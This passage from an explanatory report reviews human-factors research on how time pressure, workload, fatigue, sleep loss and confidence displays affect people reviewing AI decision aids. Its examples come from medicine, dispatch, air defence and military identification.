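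The order of events may explain it. Cao and colleagues' participants had already given an answer when the suggestion appeared, and generally kept to it. People who have already answered need time to consider a suggestion and change their minds, so a short limit favours their own answer, whereas it favours the AI's answer if that is on the screen from the start. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, offer the related explanation that people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but stop adjusting sooner under time pressure.

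Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some received a random mix that included puzzles without help. A comparison group had no AI. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted. Some of this over-reliance may have been a reasonable choice to settle for an acceptable medicine and move on.

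To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The timers made participants feel rushed, but participants could still answer after the 60 seconds and had the same total time with or without the timers.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. People without AI cut their average time per puzzle from 63 to 41 seconds when the timers were on, and their accuracy scores hardly changed (0.58 and 0.59). Among people who saw the recommendation immediately, over-reliance was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had worked a timed shift kept up a similar pace after the timers were removed.

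The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them. This time the timers significantly increased over-reliance among people who saw the recommendation immediately (p = 0.008). With timers, these people also answered faster than those who gave their own answer first, with about the same accuracy. The carry-over in the first experiment is a reason for designers to be cautious about visible countdowns, since a timer that appears only at busy periods might continue to affect how people work afterward.

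People also differed a great deal in how much they relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into heavier and lighter over-reliers, and could predict from the first ten minutes which group a person would be in for the last ten. The strength of that result implies that about two in three people stayed in the same group, compared with one in two by chance. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a mix of help, the lighter group did better than both people without AI and the AI alone, but the heavier group did not. Over-reliance was only marginally linked to personality, so a short trial with known errors is probably a better way to identify heavy over-reliers than a personality questionnaire.

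### Harder prescriptions without more automation bias

Lyell and colleagues found no sign that complex cases or interruptions increased automation bias, though they had expected both to do so. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe medicines in nine simulated cases, each with one medicine that would be dangerous for the patient. In some cases, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine, and in others it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining cases, the students had no warnings. The researchers told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against an on-screen drug reference.

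Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and made them find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose. The table shows the percentage of students who made each error:

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, faulty alerts | Withheld the safe medicine after a false alert |
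|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts caused many errors in every type of case, but no more in complex or interrupted cases than in simple ones. Students made slightly fewer errors with faulty alerts in complex cases, though the differences were not statistically significant. Lyell and colleagues cite a similar result by Goddard and colleagues, who found that harder cases lowered general practitioners' unaided accuracy but did not affect how often they followed wrong advice.

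In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published an analysis of cognitive load in the same experiment. They had expected high load to cause automation bias. Their 2019 paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recounts that students who missed the dangerous medicine had instead experienced lower load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for false alerts. Students who put less effort into checking would experience less load and also miss more errors, so the lower load may be a sign of shallow checking and not its cause. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a heavier load protects people from error.

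The 2019 analysis found that students were about as likely to open the reference for the relevant medicine in complex cases as in simple ones. But in cases where they opened any reference, they spent 33.6 per cent of their working time reading references if the case was simple and 19.5 per cent if it was complex. The median simple case took two minutes 45 seconds, and the median complex case took five minutes 25 seconds. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 in a complex one, although complex cases had more than twice as much to check. Reading time per medicine therefore fell from about 18 seconds to eight.

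Errors did not rise as well, which is puzzling. The checks may already have been too poor for extra load to make much difference. Students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines even in simple cases. Of those who opened the reference that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9 per cent still followed the alarm. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because the researchers chose its sample size to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points.

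The students also had no deadline and no other task besides the prescriptions. They could take twice as long over a complex case, and after an interruption the half-finished order was still on the screen to remind them where they were. The results are good evidence that difficult cases and brief interruptions do not always increase automation bias, but they provide little evidence about a doctor who has ten seconds for the order while monitoring another patient.

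### Too little to do

Too little work might also harm checking. According to the underload hypothesis, when automation does most of a job, people's attention shrinks to match the low demand, or they monitor less, and they then perform badly when they have to step in. The evidence for this is mixed. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored best when they had nothing else to do, though each session lasted only 30 minutes. Long, quiet shifts also involve fatigue, which is a separate problem.

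*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how well people took over when automation stopped. Participants who reported higher workload than others were less accurate after taking over, the opposite of what would be expected if underload were the main problem with highly automated systems. Those who felt more engaged in the task responded faster. Engagement may therefore matter more than the amount of work, although these are correlations and the study did not replicate several similar earlier findings.

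*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* gives some support to the underload hypothesis. When crew members worked with high automation, their eyelids opened 1.4 millimetres less and their pupils were 0.15 millimetres narrower, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had relaxed too much. But eyelid opening fell even more when crew members received cues through two senses instead of one, yet they answered more questions correctly. A narrower eye opening is therefore weak evidence of inattention.

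Neither result justifies giving reviewers extra work to keep them alert. An unrelated task would take attention away from checking AI outputs. If reviewers in a quiet post need more to do, work that requires them to examine the same evidence seems safer, but these studies did not test it.

### Predicting the effect on a new task

Suppose an emergency dispatch centre introduces software that flags probable cardiac arrests during calls. The centre first needs to know how accurate call takers are without the software on a busy shift, not in an unhurried test, because software that is less accurate than a careful call taker may still be more accurate than a rushed one. Relying on the software more under pressure should prevent some errors if it is clearly more accurate than call takers working at that pace, but will cause errors if it is less accurate.

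An emergency call centre should measure how long a useful check of the AI's output takes. If listening for abnormal breathing takes 20 seconds and the call taker has 10, motivation and training will not make up the difference. If the call taker has enough time but is also typing an address and finding an ambulance, they will probably put those tasks first because they visibly need doing. Removing one of those tasks for the first half-minute should help more than a reminder to be careful.

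The effect of time pressure should depend on when the flag appears. If it appears at the start, rushed call takers will probably accept more flags, both right and wrong. If it appears after they have made their own assessment, they will probably keep more of their own answers and may ignore good advice. When calls are complicated but have no strict time limit, the first effects should be longer calls and less checking per item, possibly with no visible change in errors.

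The size of these effects is much harder to predict. The countdown changed the weight pathologists gave to advice by only 0.06. In the same study, reliance fell by about the same amount with each higher band of years of professional experience. The effect might be larger when the pressure comes from a growing queue, which Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge is more typical of clinical work than a countdown on each image. The dispatch centre would therefore learn more from a trial that replays the calls from its busiest hour, with some wrong flags included, than from one that puts a timer on single calls.

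## Fatigue, sleep loss and long shifts

A replay of one busy hour would show how call takers review flags when fresh, but not how they do so at the end of a night shift. Fatigue has at least three sources. The need for sleep builds with time awake, and the body clock makes its effects worst in the early morning. Attention also declines with time on task within a single stretch of work, even in someone who slept well. Finally, monitoring a system that rarely needs intervention causes boredom, which researchers call passive fatigue.

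A night shift can combine fatigue, sleep loss and long hours. *Comparison of controller attention decrease during different break patterns in night shifts* (Fricke-Ernst, Kluge and Kötteritzsch, 2011) examined a request to lengthen the middle stretch of air traffic controllers' night shifts on the grounds that traffic was light. It cites earlier research in which safety risks rose from the second hour of work without a break. Light traffic lowers workload but makes boredom more likely, so it is a doubtful reason for a longer stretch.

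### The vigilance decrement

Research on time on task began when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In an experiment published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a hand move round a blank clock face in small, equal steps and reporting the occasional larger jump. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In most such tasks, false alarms fall along with detections, which suggests that people become less willing to report a signal rather than less able to see it.

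Psychologists still disagree about why sustained attention declines. According to resource theory, sustained attention is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Grier et al. (2003) defended this view, pointing out that people find vigilance tasks mentally demanding, which is hard to explain if they are merely under-aroused. The theory also predicts a steeper decline on harder tasks. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite a 1995 meta-analysis in which sensitivity did fall more as tasks became harder.

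The rival view is that the task is too dull to hold attention. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* distinguishes two versions. In one, people become mindless and respond automatically. In the other, their minds wander to thoughts unrelated to the task. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* gives this view some support, since the promise of money should not restore depleted resources. A resource theorist could reply that people always keep some resources in reserve and use them when the reward is high enough.

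*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) describes a third account, in which people move their effort elsewhere when continuing no longer seems worth it, and notes that several of these mechanisms can operate at once. The distinction matters in practice because depleted people need rest, while bored people need a reason to stay engaged. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that regular feedback reduced the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depended on cognitive ability.

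Mackworth's participants had to notice the signal without a prompt, so his result applies most directly to omission errors. When an output is waiting on the screen for a decision, the reviewer knows when to look, and fatigue can do harm only by affecting how well they check it or whether they respond.

### Two hours with four drones

Wohleber et al. studied both effects in 131 students, who supervised four simulated drones for two hours and were deliberately given little to do. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked some of the tanks in a photograph as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Students had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation, and could check it by looking for slight differences in the tanks' dimensions and gun length. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for about half the students and 86.7 per cent for the rest.

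With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held up for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearly finished, which probably prompted a final effort. They also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

The students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations about the tanks as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to save effort by relying on it more. At first they confirmed more than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they confirmed too few. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016) had already reported from the same experiment that reliance fell less when the software was reliable. The later paper suggests that students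 treated judging the software's advice as an extra task and stopped doing it when they tired. Accuracy also fell, so the drop in confirmations did not mean that students were checking better.

Some of the decline may have come from hard images rather than fatigue. Each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine images of each kind. In the easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, both groups did worse in the second and fourth blocks and better in the third. Fatigue is unlikely to come and go like that, but a few hard images in those blocks would produce the pattern. The groups differed most on the tanks in the seventh block, where accuracy was two standard deviations below its starting level with the less reliable software and about 0.4 below it with the more reliable software. That fits the researchers' suggestion that less reliable software tires people faster, although hard images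 would also lower accuracy more where the software was less help.

Overload, like boredom, can lead people to neglect tasks and use automation less. Wohleber et al. report that Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, found both tendencies when they made the same simulator very demanding. So a supervisor who sees a reviewer accepting fewer outputs can't tell from that alone whether the reviewer has too much to do or too little.

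### Twenty-four hours awake

Time awake had a different effect on 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), they searched sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours, at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning, with no sleep or caffeine between sessions. In three sessions, software circled objects that might be the main target, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at constant but secret rates. In the other session, which was either the first morning session or the evening one, participants searched without help.

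Participants also rated their confidence in each object they reported, from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to measure insight, meaning how well confidence separated correct detections from false alarms. A score of 1 means that every correct detection received a higher rating than every false alarm, and 0.5 means that confidence was no guide at all. The results for the sessions with software were:

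| Measure | Rested (first 07:00 or 18:00) | 00:30 | 07:00 next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Insight score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

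Participants found as many targets after a night awake as when rested, and finished sooner. But they became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. Smith and colleagues propose that people can still do a practised visual search after losing sleep, as long as they are alert enough to see the objects, but that judging their own accuracy depends on the prefrontal cortex, which is more sensitive to sleep loss. This poorer self-assessment matters in this job because the navy uses the confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object.

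The steady detection rate can't be attributed to the software. Rested participants found about the same share of targets with it (79.4 per cent) as without it (78.7 per cent), and nobody worked without it at night for comparison. In an earlier study by the same group, trained personnel kept up their performance overnight without such help.

Every participant's sleepiest session was also their last, so practice could have hidden some damage to detection. Trust could have fallen because participants kept seeing false circles, not because they were tired. Participants also made relatively fewer false alarms at night. If they stopped reporting the objects they doubted most, their average confidence in the remaining false alarms would rise without any loss of insight. This could explain part of the measured drop in insight, but not all of it, because false alarms were equally rare at 00:30, when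 confidence in them had barely changed.

### What tired people give up

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that lost sleep made people check a decision aid more carefully. They used the life-support simulation from Manzey and colleagues' experiments, in which participants had to open readings to see them. Each of 32 engineering students worked one session by day and one from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92 per cent and 19.6 seconds by day.

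Late in the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who met it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The size of the night-time benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and made up of different people, but the checking logs are also consistent with a benefit.

This care slowed the students on one of their two side tasks. At night they took longer to respond to an icon that appeared at random, and their responses slowed further as the session went on. They also rated the work as more effortful, but they did not do measurably worse at their other side task, recording carbon dioxide levels. When the researchers took the aid away for the last 40 minutes, students whose aid had carried out the repairs were slower to diagnose faults at night than by day. Those whose aid had only diagnosed the fault showed no such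 difference.

The psychologist Robert Hockey calls this pattern compensatory control. People under strain try harder to protect the goal they consider most important and let less important goals slip. Whether fatigue harms review therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer sees checking as the main job. Reichenbach and colleagues had warned their students to check every diagnosis. In earlier sleep-loss experiments without such an aid, operators maintained their fault diagnosis but sampled less information and did worse on side tasks. A tired dispatcher who sees sending the ambulance as the main job and verifying the software's flag as a formality might keep dispatching well but check the flag less carefully.

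Extra care also took little time in this experiment. Each 40-minute block had six faults, so three more seconds per fault added less than 20 seconds, and an alarm announced every fault. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the result may hold only when workload is fairly low and people need something to do to stay awake. The drone students also had little to do, and their instructions gave the surveillance images top priority, yet they neglected more of the images over time. One possible reason is that they faced 120 images in two hours, and no alarm marked the important ones.

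### Comparing people with themselves

Fatigue and workload also vary within a shift, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested whether those changes predict who will notice when automation misses something. In simulated air traffic control, 204 students worked with automation that either resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself or highlighted pairs that might conflict. The automation missed six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve. The simulation paused every three minutes so they could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10.

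Between-person effects describe how people differ from one another, for example whether those who are generally more tired miss more conflicts. Within-person effects describe how each person varies around their own average. If one student usually rates their fatigue at 3 and another at 6, a rating of 5 means the first is more tired than usual and the second is less tired than usual. Within-person comparisons also remove differences in how people use the scale.

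For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average before a missed conflict, their odds of resolving it were 1.75 times lower. The odds were 1.40 times lower for each extra point of fatigue and 1.36 times higher for each extra point of trust. A student who normally resolves 70 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 57 per cent with one extra point of workload, about 63 per cent with one extra point of fatigue, and about 76 per cent with one extra point of trust.

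The between-person effects were weaker. Each point of fatigue above the group's average lowered the odds by a factor of only 1.13, and students with generally higher workload did no worse across the two kinds of automation combined. Workload and fatigue tended to rise together, but the researchers analysed each rating in a separate model, so the two within-person effects probably overlap. A busy stretch of traffic could also have raised workload ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot.

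The result for trust is surprising because more trust should lead to less monitoring, and so to more missed conflicts. The same group had found roughly this in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), where a rise in trust slowed people's responses to the automation's failures, except among those whose trust was generally low. The 2025 paper suggests that rising trust may reflect a better sense of what the automation will catch. This is plausible for the version that highlighted pairs, where students saw its output constantly and the effect was clearest. Students may also have given higher trust ratings when they felt in control of the traffic, and caught more conflicts for the same reason.

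Both explanations are uncertain. The version that resolved conflicts by itself was the same in both studies. With that version, the 2022 results for trust and fatigue did not recur in 2025, and workload predicted failures only in the later study. There is therefore little evidence to support a system that changes a reviewer's duties whenever their trust ratings rise.

### Asking reviewers whether they are fit

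People can tell that they are sleepy. The seabed searchers' sleepiness ratings rose from about 4 to 8 out of 9 over the night, in line with their time awake. They were less good at judging which of their decisions were wrong. A tired reviewer may therefore be right about being exhausted but still finding targets, yet be too confident in a particular false alarm. An organisation that sends only low-confidence decisions for a second opinion would miss more errors at the end of a night, when second opinions are most needed.

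Asking about sleepiness also misses other kinds of fatigue. Only three of the searchers' ratings changed between the start and end of a session, even though sessions averaged more than an hour. Asking only at the start of a shift would also have missed the drone students' decline, since their accuracy on the tanks began to fall only after 45 minutes.

The air traffic results suggest asking people to rate their fatigue repeatedly and comparing each rating with that person's own norm rather than a single cut-off for all staff. But this takes many ratings per person, and reviewers in a live operation can't pause incoming work to give them. They may also understate their fatigue if admitting it would reduce their pay or leave a colleague short-handed.

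Objective tests may also miss an unfit reviewer. On a standard reaction-time test, students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study averaged 309 milliseconds after a night awake and 293 by day. With a difference that small, a test is unlikely to show that a particular reviewer is unfit unless there is a record of the same person's rested scores. Slower responses on side tasks may be a more useful warning, because they can appear while the reviewer's checking still looks sound.

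Good performance on routine cases also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will cope when conditions change. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* describes an experiment with 26 adults, half of whom stayed awake for 62 hours. Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* that sleep loss made it harder for those participants to adapt their decisions to new circumstances. Few reviewers stay awake that long, but a milder form of the problem would matter when a reliable aid suddenly starts to fail.

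The safest approach is for supervisors to relieve reviewers who say they are unfit, but not to let reviewers who say they are fine work past the limits on working hours.

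## How confidence is displayed

Many decision aids display a confidence figure to help reviewers decide how far to trust an output. Some figures describe the system's general reliability, such as "This system is right 90 per cent of the time", and are the same for every case. Others describe the present case, such as "Hostile, 62 per cent", and should fall when the input is poor, for example when a radar return is weak or a scan is blurred.

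Displayed confidence can help a reviewer choose what to check only if it is specific to each case. In the earlier example of 80 cases an hour, checks missed one error in five, and a reviewer who checked 60 cases at random caught an average of 2.4 of the four errors. If all four errors were among the 60 outputs with the lowest confidence, a reviewer who checked those would catch an average of 3.2.

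### Weighing the aid against one's own judgement

Suppose an approaching aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time judges it friendly, and the aid classifies it as hostile. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely than usual to be wrong about aircraft that fool the reviewer. If a is the share of cases in which the aid is right, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are

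a / (1 − a) × 0.3 / 0.7

If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 9 × 0.43, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a 79 per cent chance. If the aid is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 × 0.43, or 0.64 to 1, which is a 39 per cent chance. The reviewer should therefore accept the first aid's answer and overrule the second's.

This only works if the displayed figure is accurate. If the display shows 90 per cent but the aid is right only 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 50 per cent, but a reviewer who believes the display will act as if it were 79 per cent.

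When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should follow the aid over their own judgement only if the aid is right more often. In air defence, shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile one through may not be equally bad. If the first is nine times as bad, the reviewer should fire only when the aircraft is at least 90 per cent likely to be hostile. The aid would then have to be right about 95.5 per cent of the time to justify firing on an aircraft the reviewer thinks is friendly.

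### Calibration and discrimination

An AI aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, a developer collects the outputs that the aid marked as 90 per cent likely, checks whether about 90 per cent were right, and does the same for other levels of confidence. The result holds only for cases like those tested, so an aid that is well calibrated on clear images may be overconfident on images obscured by smoke.

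Calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for finding errors. If an aid is right 75 per cent of the time and displays "75 per cent" beside every output, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer cannot tell from them which outputs to doubt. To help the reviewer find errors, the aid must tend to give wrong outputs lower confidence than right ones, a property researchers call discrimination.

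The table shows how the two properties affect decisions. The aid is right in 90 per cent of cases in the clearer half and 60 per cent in the harder half. The reviewer, who is right 70 per cent of the time in both halves, believes the display and follows either the aid or their own judgement, whichever seems more reliable.

| Display | Shown in clearer half | Shown in harder half | When the reviewer follows the aid | Final accuracy |
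|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reliability | 75% | 75% | Always | 75% |
| Accurate confidence | 90% | 60% | Clearer half only | 80% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | Always | 75% |
| Underconfident | 65% | 55% | Never | 70% |

The overconfident and underconfident displays separate the two halves as well as the accurate one does, so a developer with enough past results could correct their labels and raise final accuracy to 80 per cent. Relabelling cannot do this for an aid that gives every output the same confidence.

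Reviewers are poorly placed to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that people had difficulty noticing when an AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and that the miscalibration led them to rely on the AI inappropriately. Telling people about the miscalibration helped them recognise it, but they then trusted the AI less and rejected too much of its good advice, so their decisions did not improve.

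### Telling people how reliable an aid is

A system's general reliability is worth knowing because people are bad at estimating it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied this with a simulation of a device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. The real device sends a laser query from the soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If nothing replies, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder.

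Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability of a combat identification device, but relied on it appropriately once the researchers told them the true figure. The researchers judged reliance by comparing participants' readiness to shoot with the level that would be best given the share of enemies and the value of each outcome.

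However, a reliability figure that is accurate in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose one in five friendly transponders fails. Among 50 enemies and 50 friendly soldiers, the device gets no reply from 60 people, of whom 83 per cent are enemies. Among 10 enemies and 90 friendly soldiers, it gets no reply from 28 people, of whom only 36 per cent are enemies. Although the device works equally well in both places, a soldier who learned its reliability in the first would be far too ready to shoot in the second.

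A single accuracy figure can also hide a difference in accuracy between an aid's alarms and its non-alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that designers make automated target recognition systems quick to raise an alarm, to reduce the risk of missing a target. Alarms from such a system may often be false even though the system is usually right when it raises none, so a reviewer needs a separate figure for each case.

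### Showing confidence in the present case

The best-known evidence for displaying updated confidence comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft, with 30 instructor pilots each flying 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

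Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response from ice on the wings, so persisting with the wrong one makes things worse. But the experiment can't show whether the trend helped or a single current figure would have worked as well.

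Later experiments found that people use confidence information about individual recommendations but don't necessarily make better decisions with it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw whether confidence in each recommendation was rated "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They agreed less often with the lower-confidence advice, so they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones. Their overall accuracy was no higher than that of participants who saw no confidence information.

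In a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), participants predicted from census data whether someone had a high income, with help from an AI. They followed the AI more when it displayed high confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that better-calibrated trust is not enough to improve accuracy unless people know something the AI doesn't.

In the running example, suppose the reviewer is also less accurate on harder cases, and is right 80 per cent of the time in the clearer half and 60 per cent in the harder half. Final accuracy is then 75 per cent with or without a display of accurate confidence, because the reviewer should follow the aid in the clearer half and is only as accurate as the aid in the harder half. Low confidence is useful when the reviewer can turn to something better than the aid, such as a second sensor, a colleague or more time.

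### Numbers, words, colours and trends

A percentage gives the most detail, and a reviewer can compare it directly with their own record. But it can look more precise than it is, and few people can combine probabilities in their heads while a queue builds up.

Words are quicker to read than numbers but mean different things to different people. In 1951, US intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant chances ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. A display can avoid this by defining each word, for example "likely (70 to 85 per cent)", but the reviewer then has to read a number too.

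Colour bands have the same weakness as words, and their effect also depends heavily on where the designer puts the boundaries. If green starts at 80 per cent, an output at 81 looks the same as one at 99 but very different from one at 79. The most useful boundary is the point where the reviewer's decision should change. In the aircraft example, that point is 70 per cent if both mistakes are equally bad and 95.5 per cent if shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times worse. A single colour scheme is therefore unlikely to suit every reviewer and decision.

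Graphics can show finer differences in confidence without a number. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying the reliability of the soldiers' identification device. People distinguished friends from enemies better with a mesh pattern that broke up as reliability fell than with a pie chart. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the reliability of that identification than when the two were shown separately. In a second experiment with brief still images, the mesh helped only at lower levels of reliability. Bryant describes an earlier experiment with similar results.

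Displaying an identification and its confidence level together probably helps because reviewers see both at once. A separate gauge requires a second look, which busy reviewers may skip for the same reasons they skip other checks.

Some displays show the facts that determine confidence instead of a confidence figure. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes an aid for locating objectives. The aid pointed to the wrong place whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. One version of the display gave the data's age and the number of sensors in words. Another drew a circle for each sensor, which darkened as the data aged. A reviewer who knows the 24-hour rule can apply it exactly to "15 h old", but has to estimate the data's age from the shade of a circle.

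Trend lines are most useful when a case develops over time and the reviewer can still change what they do, as in the icing experiment. Seeing confidence fall from 90 to 65 per cent over a minute gives the reviewer a warning that a steady 65 per cent would not. Trend lines don't apply to a single X-ray, because there is no change over time to show.

### Cadets and the public

Military officers might respond differently from the public to statements about an aid's quality. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

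Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each identification, and something hid part of the aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the "high-confidence" condition, the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". In the "low-confidence" condition, it was "still undergoing testing". The main results were:

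| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, high-confidence adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, low-confidence adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

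Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group responded much to whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust in AI than the public, and tentatively link this to the cadets' education and training.

The West Point study is weaker evidence about confidence displays than it may seem. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's "own confidence indicators". But the descriptions cadets read covered how much testing the adviser had undergone, which did not help them decide which recommendations to doubt. The researchers also randomised whether each recommendation was right, so the well-tested adviser was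 no more accurate than the other. Cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the experiment could not test whether their reliance matched the adviser's real accuracy.

The paper's summary statistics show cadets switching after 14 per cent of recommendations and the public after 23 per cent, about twice the rates in its text. In each group, the text's rates for the two descriptions of the adviser add up to roughly the overall figure. This would happen if the researchers had divided the switches in each condition by all recommendations rather than by those in that condition alone. If so, cadets switched about 17 per cent of the time for the well-tested adviser and 9 per cent for the other, while the public switched about 23 per cent of the time for both. The contrast between the groups would remain, but both would have been more open to advice than the rates in the text suggest.

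The figures for right advice have a more serious problem. According to the paper, they cover only AI recommendations that contradicted the person's first answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so they should have received about 524 recommendations in total. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of those should have contradicted the cadet, yet the analysis includes 516. The 44.4 per cent who "rejected" right advice therefore probably include many cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. This makes the similar figures for the two groups poor evidence that the groups were equally averse to algorithms.

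The result for wrong advice is more robust. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. They estimated that cadets followed 8.3 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while the public followed 18.2 per cent. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because they followed wrong advice only 20 times.

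Skill may still explain part of the difference. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. Five practice rounds are also too few to measure each person's skill well, so adjusting for the score may not remove the effect of skill. In addition, the public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common.

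The original survey supports an explanation based on skill. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults, including the 702. Describing an AI as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points overall. But people with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while those with low scores switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets may have paid attention to the description because they were good at the task, whether or not their military education mattered.

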